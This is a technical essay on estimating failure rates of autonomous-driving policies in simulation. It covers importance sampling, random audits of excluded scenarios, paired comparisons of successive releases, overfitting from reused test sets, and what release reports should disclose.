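Arief and colleagues first tested Deep-PrAE on an artificial problem with two variables, two failure regions and failure probabilities such as 4 × 10⁻²⁴. A sampler built from a single Gaussian found only one of the regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its reported error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, the search that Norden and colleagues used on OpenPilot, gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Deep-PrAE's upper bound stayed above the true value in every setting, even though the method was trained on the scenarios that the single-Gaussian search had produced.

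A sampler with two Gaussians also did well on this problem, but a developer would have to know that there were two regions. The 2021 version includes a problem with five variables in which failures lie in every direction from the centre. On that problem, samplers with 25, 50 and 75 Gaussians all gave estimates that were too low, again with small reported errors. In another experiment, on random walks, Deep-PrAE's bounds were valid but up to 2.5 times the true probability.

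In the driving experiment, a simulated car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model followed another for 60 seconds. The lead car changed its acceleration at random every four seconds, which gives 15 variables. The single Gaussian and splitting gave stable estimates of the crash rate, but these were lower than those from a 64-Gaussian sampler and a variant of Deep-PrAE. Arief and colleagues conclude that the first two estimates were too low. They are probably right, but random simulation produced no crashes, so they had no true rate to compare with. They checked monotonicity by plotting pairs of variables drawn from five of the 15. The plots support the assumption but don't prove it, so the driving bound is less certain than the bounds in the artificial problems.

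Most later work tries to find all the failure regions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses samplers that produce extreme values more often, after a conventional sampler found only two of three failure regions. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025), two existing adaptive methods gave biased estimates, and the bias tended to grow with fewer samples or rarer failures. That paper's own method was essentially unbiased in most cases. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) shows that when there are four symmetric failure regions and a sampler targets only one, its estimate converges to a quarter of the true probability. The paper corrects this by sampling around all four. These researchers could check their answers because they had designed the failure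 regions, but a developer testing a real driving policy does not know how many there are.

Another approach is to widen the confidence interval. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) extends an empirical Bernstein bound to weighted samples. Such bounds generally include a term for the largest possible result, so a possible weight of 1,800 widens the interval even if no observed failure has that weight. They cannot account for scenarios that have no chance of being selected.

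### The random audit sample

With a finite pool, the developer can check the excluded scenarios without assuming anything about where the failures lie. Once the selection is final, the developer draws a random audit sample from the excluded scenarios, runs the policy under test on every scenario in the sample, and counts the failures. The developer must fix the sample size in advance.

If the policy fails a fraction p of the excluded scenarios, the chance of finding no failures in n random runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2025) uses the same expression to warn that a small pilot sample may contain no failures. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

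(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If an audit of 3,000 excluded scenarios finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 0.1%. Among 720,000 excluded scenarios, this still allows up to about 720 collisions, more than half the number in the whole Zoox pool. An audit of 30,000 that finds no failures lowers the limit to 0.01%, or about 72 collisions. The next table also gives the limits for audits that find failures.

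| Failures in the audit | 95% upper limit on the rate | Estimate and limit, 3,000 runs | Estimate and limit, 30,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 0, up to 720 | 0, up to 72 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 240, up to 1,140 | 24, up to 114 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 480, up to 1,510 | 48, up to 151 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,200, up to 2,520 | 120, up to 252 |

Even the smaller audit would probably have exposed the error in the opening example. The new policy has 900 collisions in the easy stratum, so 3,000 random runs from it would include 3.75 collisions on average, and only about 2% of such audits would include none. Each collision found would add 240 to the estimate, so the estimated total would average 1,300, the correct value. The audit in effect makes the excluded scenarios another stratum with a known sampling rate.

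The limit for the whole pool is the sum of the limits for the selected and excluded scenarios. Adding two 95% limits guarantees only 90% confidence, because either could be wrong. For 95% overall, the developer can use a 97.5% limit for each part. If the audit finds no failures, its limit then rises from 3/n to 3.7/n. With 3,000 audit runs, that is an increase from 720 to about 885 collisions.

### Dividing a fixed budget

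Runs on selected scenarios find more faults, while audit runs reduce the number of failures that could remain undetected. The next table divides 40,000 runs between the two. The policy collides in 400 of the 80,000 selected scenarios, and audit runs drawn from the other 720,000 find no collisions. The margin is the 95% upper limit for the selected scenarios minus their estimate.

| Audit runs | Runs on selected scenarios | Collisions found | Margin for selected scenarios | Collisions allowed among the excluded | Sum of the last two |
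|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39,000 | 195 | 47 | 2,160 | 2,207 |
| 4,000 | 36,000 | 180 | 49 | 540 | 589 |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 | 54 | 216 | 270 |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 66 | 108 | 174 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 93 | 72 | 165 |
| 36,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 147 | 60 | 207 |

(The margins are somewhat too wide in the first rows, because those tests use up much of the selected group.)

Total uncertainty is smallest when the audit takes between half and three-quarters of the budget, and it changes little within that range. A team that mainly wants to find faults to repair would choose one of the upper rows, but it should not then publish a failure rate for the whole pool. Increasing the audit from 1,000 runs to 4,000 lowers the number of collisions found only from 195 to 180, and it cuts the number that could remain among the excluded scenarios by three-quarters.

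The developer can also start from the claim. If it can tolerate T undetected failures among N excluded scenarios, the audit needs about 3N/T runs without a failure. Tolerating 130 collisions, a tenth of the Zoox total, takes about 16,600 runs. A claim that the policy fails fewer than one scenario in 100,000 is much more expensive. It allows fewer than eight failures in the pool of 800,000, and ruling out eight among the excluded scenarios would take about 225,000 runs, nearly a third of them. (The exact calculation for a finite pool gives this figure. The 3/n rule would give 270,000.)

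### Cheaper signals

Several signals can show, without a large audit, where the selector is likely to miss failures. The simplest is disagreement between two independently built selectors, such as one trained on past collisions and one based on rules about distance and speed. Scenarios that one ranks high and the other ranks low are good candidates for extra runs.

The overlap between the two selectors also gives a rough estimate of what both miss. Biologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking the animals in one catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second. Suppose one selected set contains 100 of the policy's failures, the other contains 80, and 40 are in both. The second set contains 40% of the first set's failures. If it contains the same share of all failures, the total is 80/0.4, or 200. The two sets together contain 140, so about 60 are missing from both.

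That calculation assumes that the selectors miss failures independently. Two selectors trained on the same old releases will tend to miss the same failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If both give low scores to empty roads, failures in which the policy drifts off an empty road will not affect the calculation.

Failures on the road are stronger evidence. The developer can score every collision and safety-related disengagement from recent driving and count how many fall below the cut-off. If six of 20 do, the selector misses an estimated 30% of such failures, with a 95% interval from 12% to 54%. Even one failure below the cut-off shows that the selector misses that kind of failure. But road failures are few, they usually involve an earlier release, and the fleet may not have saved those that didn't set off a trigger.

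A developer can also measure how far each scenario lies from the selector's training data, using embeddings like those at Zoox and Waymo. A score for a distant scenario is an extrapolation, so it is less trustworthy. However, a short distance doesn't prove safety, because a new policy can fail in situations that are common in the training data. The distance also doesn't reflect anything the embedding leaves out, such as glare on a camera.

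Results from a related policy or a simpler simulator can also help identify suspicious scenarios. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) notes that failures in these stand-ins often do not occur in the target system. Its method corrects the stand-in's predictions with a limited number of target tests, then chooses new tests that are likely to fail and different from one another. In driving and robotics tasks, it found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. The method also prioritises realistic scenarios similar to those already on record, which suits a search for likely failures but leaves unusual ones less explored.

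These signals can guide extra runs, but they do not give an upper limit on the number of missed failures. If the developer uses them to choose part of the audit, the rest must still be chosen at random, and the two parts need separate records or correct combined weights.

### Failures that no audit of the pool can find

An audit can only draw scenarios from the pool. If the fleet recorded no driving in snow, an audit of any size will find no failures in snow. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers cannot identify every relevant driving condition in advance, and they know of no method that completely defines an operational design domain.

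Short scenarios may also leave out failures that develop over a longer drive. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tested the open-source driving software Autoware in continuous traffic on a route through the Mcity test environment. In one case, the software planned a new path, which triggered an unknown error and left the vehicle stuck. A pool of ten-second clips could easily lack this failure because each run starts with the software in working order.

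A developer can use the pool itself to estimate roughly how much it lacks. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If a developer groups 800,000 scenarios by type and finds 400 types with only one member, about 0.05% of future scenarios will be of a type missing from the pool. That is nearly a third of the Zoox pool's collision rate, so failures in new types of scenario could matter a great deal. The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides the types, and it assumes that future driving will resemble the recorded driving.

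If the simulator reproduces only half of the collisions that would happen on the road, an audit without failures limits the real collision rate to 6/n instead of 3/n. False collisions make the estimated rate too high, so engineers should inspect every failure. They also need to inspect some of the passes, because a missed collision is recorded as a pass.

Running more simulations cannot remove this error. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an invented vehicle that has 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios. After improvements to the simulator, a comparison shows with 95% confidence that the simulated near-miss rate is within two percentage points of the road rate. The developer then runs 50,000 simulations and measures a rate of 2.83%, with a sampling error of about 0.15 points either way. Allowing for the two-point difference gives an interval of 0.7% to 5.0% for the road rate, at 90%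 confidence. The 500 road scenarios alone give about 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence, so the 50,000 simulations did not make the estimate more precise.

For collisions, the allowance would have to be far smaller. An audit limit of 0.01% gives little information about the collision rate on the road if the simulator's rate could be wrong by even a tenth of a percentage point. Zhao and colleagues add that a simulator can match the overall failure rate and still produce very different failures, so the developer also has to compare the types of failure in simulation with those on the road.

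## Comparing successive versions on a reused set

A random audit measures what one selector misses for one policy. But developers test successive releases, and they often keep the old test set and add scenarios that version 1 failed. Engineers then repair version 2 until it passes those scenarios, so it scores well on a set that contains few scenarios exposing its own weaknesses.

An invented example shows how the error builds up. Every version fails 100 scenarios in a pool of 10,000, so the true failure rate stays at 1%. After each release, the team adds every new failure to the test set and fixes 90 of that release's 100 failures. Each round of fixes causes 90 new failures in scenarios outside the set.

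| Version | Scenarios in the set | Failures in the set | Rate on the set | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 190 | 10 | 5.3% | 1% |
| 4 | 280 | 10 | 3.6% | 1% |
| 5 | 370 | 10 | 2.7% | 1% |

The measured rate falls by almost three-quarters between versions 2 and 5, but version 5 is no safer than version 2. After one round of this loop, Repaired A passed every scenario that A had failed but failed 60 new scenarios.

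### Selection and tuning

Such a table can have two causes. One is the selection of scenarios, which can favour a new version even if its engineers have never seen the set, just as Test14-hard favoured planners that differed from PDM-Closed.

The other cause is tuning, in which engineers adjust the policy until it passes these particular scenarios, and the adjustment does not carry over to similar ones. For example, they might make the car brake a tenth of a second earlier because this turns one recorded cut-in from a failure into a pass. Tuning can bias the results even on a set that began as a random sample.

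The developer can separate the causes by splitting the pool at random before looking for version 1's failures. Engineers see only the failures from the first half. The second half supplies a hidden set of version 1's failures and a random sample. In this invented example, the simulator gives the same result every time, so luck doesn't affect the results.

| Set | Failures of version 1 | Failures of version 2 | Reduction |
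|---|---|---|---|
| 200 old failures that engineers saw | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 200 old failures that they did not see | 200 | 60 | 70% |
| 40,000 random scenarios | 400 | 280 | 30% |

The drop from 95% to 70% comes from tuning, because some repairs work only on the scenarios in the test set. Most also work on scenarios that the engineers never saw. The drop from 70% to 30% comes from selection, because a set made only of version 1's failures leaves out the 160 random scenarios that only version 2 fails. Dividing 160 by version 1's 400 failures gives the 40-point drop.

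If the simulator's results vary from run to run, the developer should also rerun version 1 on both sets of old failures to allow for regression to the mean.

When a policy rarely fails, there are few failures to keep hidden from engineers. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) describes a way to get more test cases from each failure. The method extracts the root cause, generates controlled variations of the scenario, and checks that each violation still comes from that cause. After an update, engineers rerun the whole family of variations to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. A developer could show engineers half of each family and hide the rest, which would test whether a repair fixes the fault or only the recorded case. The variations can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody knows how often each occurs on the road.

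Automated retraining can have the same problem as manual repair. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SPHINX* that two scenarios may both end in a collision for different reasons. In one, the policy recognises another vehicle too late, and in the other it accelerates with too much confidence. A generator that looks only for collisions treats the two alike. Do and colleagues argue that retraining on its output can therefore improve results on a narrow set of generated cases without directly correcting the weakness that caused the collisions.

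The SPHINX method first examines which parts of the image influenced the policy and how uncertain its decisions were. A vision-language model then diagnoses the failure, and a language model plans new scenarios based on that diagnosis. Retraining on these scenarios raised the average success rates of four driving policies from 22–37% to 86–93%, compared with 58–70% after retraining with the best competing method.

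Do and colleagues conclude that SPHINX does not overfit to a narrow subset of scenarios. Their test is weak evidence because it pools the critical scenarios generated by all the compared methods, so each retrained policy is tested partly on scenarios from the generator that supplied its training data. Separate scores for each generator's scenarios would show how much this overlap helped, and a random sample of ordinary traffic would show whether the policies had become safer overall.

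### Both versions on one random sample

The cleanest comparison runs both versions on the same random sample and records the results in pairs. The 40,000 random scenarios in the example give these counts:

| | Version 2 passes | Version 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 passes | 39,440 | 160 |
| Version 1 fails | 280 | 120 |

Let n be the number of scenarios, b the number that only version 1 fails, and c the number that only version 2 fails. Then

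difference in failure rates = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The difference is (280 − 160)/40,000, or 0.30 percentage points. Its standard error is √439.6/40,000, or 0.052 points, which gives a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.40 points. In relative terms, version 2 fails 30% less often, with an interval from 21% to 38%.

Because the comparison is paired, the 120 scenarios that both versions fail add nothing to the standard error of the difference. With a separate random sample for each version, the developer would need about 61,000 runs per version instead of 40,000 for the same precision. Pairing reduces the number of runs further when the two versions share more failures.

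This design requires 80,000 simulations, and both versions pass most of the scenarios. A smaller test may be inconclusive. With 4,000 scenarios and a tenth of each count (28 against 16), the interval would run from −0.02 to 0.62 points, so the developer could not rule out that version 2 is slightly worse.

Version 1's good record can reduce the testing that version 2 needs, but only if the assessor has very good reason to believe that the update did no harm. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives a road-driving example in which a conservative assessor needs 69 million fatality-free miles to accept a safety claim about version A. Even after those miles, an assessor who is 80% confident that version B is safer than A needs another 170 million from B. At 99% confidence, B needs no further miles if A's mileage falls within a certain range. A paired test is one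 way to justify such confidence.

### A set drawn from both versions' failures

The developer can need fewer runs in the full simulator by oversampling scenarios in which either version seems likely to fail. Suppose a fast, simplified simulator runs both versions on a pool of 400,000 scenarios and flags 8,000 in which at least one version fails. The developer then draws 4,000 of the flagged scenarios and 16,000 of the other 392,000 at random, and runs both versions on them in the full simulator. Results from flagged scenarios get a weight of 2, and the others get a weight of 24.5.

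If the pool has the same failure rates as the random sample, it contains 4,400 scenarios that only one version fails. Suppose the fast simulator flags 85% of them. By the same approximation as for collision counts, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 3,740 + 24.5 × 660) ≈ 154 failures,

or 0.038 percentage points of the pool. That is about a quarter less than in the random design, with 40,000 full simulations instead of 80,000. The price is 800,000 fast runs, and the developer needs a fast simulator that predicts the full one reasonably well.

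Both versions must influence the flags. If only version 1 did, most of version 2's new failures would have a weight of 24.5, which would make the estimate less precise. The same happens to version 3 if the developer reuses the set without running version 3 in the fast simulator first.

Recorded probabilities do not guarantee that a second test will agree with the first. *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2024) repeatedly ran a published importance-sampling test on different driving algorithms and found problems with its repeatability and reliability. A developer can check for such problems by drawing the sample in two independent halves and comparing the results.

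### A sealed reserve

A sealed reserve is a random sample of scenarios that nobody on the development team runs or inspects until the release is final. Testing both versions on it gives an unbiased comparison, even if the engineers have tuned both heavily on other data. Once they have seen the results, the reserve becomes an ordinary test set, and the next release needs a new reserve.

Recording a new reserve may require little driving. In the Zoox pool, 40,000 scenarios correspond to about five days. The greater drawback is that engineers cannot use the reserve's failures to improve the release under test. At the Zoox collision rate, this withholds about 65 collisions from them.

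Wang, Guo and Shi (2026) give an unusually frank account of reuse in *AlpaSafe*. They start from Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that proposes eight trajectories at each decision. AlpaSafe is a small network that predicts each trajectory's score and its risks of collision and of leaving the road. A fixed rule discards any trajectory that another one beats on these risks, then picks the one with the highest score from the rest.

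The evaluation covers 525 simulated scenes with three decisions each. Wang and colleagues simulated all eight trajectories for each decision, 12,600 in total, so every selection method chose from the same outcomes. With AlpaSafe, 4.93% of choices led to an at-fault collision or to the vehicle leaving the road. The rate was 6.41% for the model's default choice and 6.10% for a random one.

No network scored a scene it had trained on, and the team used a separate set of 122 scenes to design the networks. But the team adopted the selection rule after analysing outcomes on the 525 scenes. Keeping the training and test scenes apart protects against overfitted networks, but it doesn't prevent people from choosing a rule because it did well on the test. Wang and colleagues therefore call the comparison "exploratory rather than an independent confirmatory test".

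The intervals for both reductions, computed by resampling whole scenes, exclude zero. They do not account for the choice of rule or the number of comparisons. The effect of this omission depends on how many rules the team considered. If a team tries ten equally good rules with independent results, the best will look about 1.5 standard errors better than their average by chance.

Another 35 scenes remain sealed and unused, but they are too few to confirm the result. With three decisions per scene, the reported rates would produce about five bad outcomes for AlpaSafe and seven for the default. Before setting any scenarios aside, a developer should decide the smallest difference that would matter and make the reserve large enough to detect it.

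### What the theory of reused test sets guarantees

Developers can overfit to a test set without seeing any of its scenarios, because each score contains some information about the set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this with random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and a holdout (a test set kept out of training) of the same size. Each example had 10,000 attributes and a label unrelated to any of them, so no classifier could average more than 50% accuracy on new data. They kept the attributes that happened to correlate with the label in both sets and built a classifier from the best 500, which was over 63% accurate on the holdout.

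Their remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the holdout reveals. In a driving test, it would compare a release's failure rate on an open set, which engineers may study, with its rate on the hidden holdout. If the two differ by less than a noisy threshold, the algorithm reports the open rate. Otherwise, it reports the holdout rate with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. When the budget reaches zero, it stops reporting rates.

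Dwork and colleagues prove that the answers stay close to the true rates even though the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout. The number of overfitted releases the method can handle grows at most with the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this quadratic limit as a shortcoming. The limit hardly matters for driving software, since a developer tests dozens or hundreds of releases.

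Rare failures are harder to handle because the guarantee concerns absolute error. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of four percentage points in their experiments. With that threshold, a release that failed 0.3% of the open set and 3% of the holdout would usually get a reported rate of 0.3%. A smaller threshold requires a far larger holdout. To estimate a failure rate p to within a relative error ε, the guarantee requires a number of scenarios proportional to 1/(pε)², while a single random test requires about 1/(pε²). For a policy that fails 0.1% of scenarios, that is 1,000 times as many, before including the proof's large constants.

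The proof also requires the holdout to be a random sample from the distribution of interest. If the holdout consists of version 1's failures, Thresholdout can limit tuning, but its estimates still apply to those failures and not to ordinary driving.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) address the narrower task of keeping an accurate record of the best score so far. Their algorithm compares each new release's failure rate with the best previous one. If the new rate is lower by at least a set margin, the algorithm publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old figure. Engineers therefore don't see small changes in the score, which are mostly noise.

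With k submissions and n test cases, the Ladder's worst error grows in proportion to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). An ordinary leaderboard's error can be much larger. In one attack, a participant submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. The apparent gain grows with √(k/n), although the combined answers are no better than guessing on new data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Several engineering teams sharing their scores would have a similar effect.

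For driving, the published bound requires an impossible amount of data, about 48 billion scenarios for 20 releases with a total error of 0.1 percentage points and a 5% chance of exceeding it. Much of that number comes from two loose assumptions. The bound allows for up to 2,000 improvements, although 20 releases can bring at most 20, and it assumes that each result varies as much as a fair coin flip. For releases that fail at most 1% of scenarios, correcting both assumptions lowers the requirement to about 2.4 million scenarios, still three times the Zoox pool.

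Blum and Hardt also give a version without a fixed margin. It publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. For pass-or-fail results, this means roughly

b − c > √(b + c).

A release that repairs two failures and breaks nothing meets this condition, because 2 is greater than 1.41. If the releases were equally safe, the new one would do better in both of these scenarios a quarter of the time. Blum and Hardt say their test has a significance level of roughly 15%, but warn that its normal approximation becomes poor when losses are close to zero.

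Reuse does not always cause harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a machine-learning contest on the platform Kaggle. The leading submissions did no better on the reused public data than on the private data. One explanation they offer is that people who only check whether a new submission clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder.

Driving engineers usually learn much more than contestants do. The number of failures in 40,000 scenarios contains at most about 15 bits of information. A list showing which 400 scenarios failed can contain about 3,200 bits, and recordings of the failures contain far more. Neither guarantee covers engineers who use that list to repair the policy.

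A stricter arrangement works better for rare failures. An independent team tests each release on a hidden random sample, tells the engineers only whether it passed, and stops using the sample once a release fails. The engineers have therefore seen only passes before each new test on that sample, so the feedback can't help them tailor a release to it. The chance of wrongly passing at least one of five unsafe releases is at most five times the chance of wrongly passing a single one. SparseValidate, a second algorithm by Dwork and colleagues, extends this argument to allow a limited number of failed tests.

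Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 1%, the sample has 40,000 scenarios, and a release passes if it fails at most 350 of them. A release at or above the limit would pass less than 1% of the time, so the chance of wrongly passing at least one of five releases stays below 5%. A release with a true failure rate of 0.7% would almost always pass.

### Refreshing or freezing the set

A frozen set of scenarios gives scores that developers can compare across years without rerunning old software, and it shows at once when an old fault returns. But it encourages developers to tune their software to those scenarios, and it becomes less representative as roads and traffic change. A refreshed set includes current driving and new kinds of failure, but a change in the score may come from the new scenarios rather than the new release.

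Norden and colleagues argue against fixed sets, but they also want developers to compare each update with previous performance, daily if necessary. A common compromise is fuzzing, which slightly varies predetermined scenarios. The researchers object that there is no obvious way to turn results on these variations into a statistical claim about performance in other scenarios.

The developer can have both by running the previous release alongside the new one on every new random sample, which doubles the number of simulations. To compare version 5 with version 1, the developer can multiply the four ratios of successive failure rates. If each ratio is as precise as the one in the paired example, the relative standard error grows from about 6% for a single ratio to about 12.5% for the product. Running version 1 directly on the latest sample avoids this growth, provided the old software still works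 in the current simulator.

For estimating failure rates, refreshing the scenario set is better than freezing it. Tuning to a frozen set can make its score worthless without any visible sign, whereas the drawbacks of refreshing are known in advance. A frozen set is still worth keeping as a regression test, with its results reported as a list of faults that have returned rather than as a rate.

### What a release report should state

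*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo evaluates a candidate release before starting fully autonomous operations in an area. The company runs the software on a set of concrete scenarios in simulation, combines the results on collisions and serious injuries, and compares them with acceptance criteria in a report. It also checks simulated results against test-track runs of the same software. To judge whether such a set treats two releases fairly, a reader needs several further statements:

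- The target distribution, including the places and dates of the driving it represents.
- The provenance record, with every source policy and its version.
- The number of earlier releases tested on the set, and whether engineers saw scores, lists of failures or recordings.
- Any change to the software, the scenarios or the definition of failure that the team made after seeing results on the set.
- The simulator version and random seeds for both releases, and the number of discarded runs.
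- The counts of scenarios that both releases failed, only the old one failed and only the new one failed, with any sampling weights.
- The interval for the difference, and whether the team fixed the number of runs in advance.
- The size of the sealed reserve, who controls it, and every occasion on which someone opened it.

If the team changed the release after seeing the results, the report should call the comparison exploratory and give the date of the next test on unseen scenarios.
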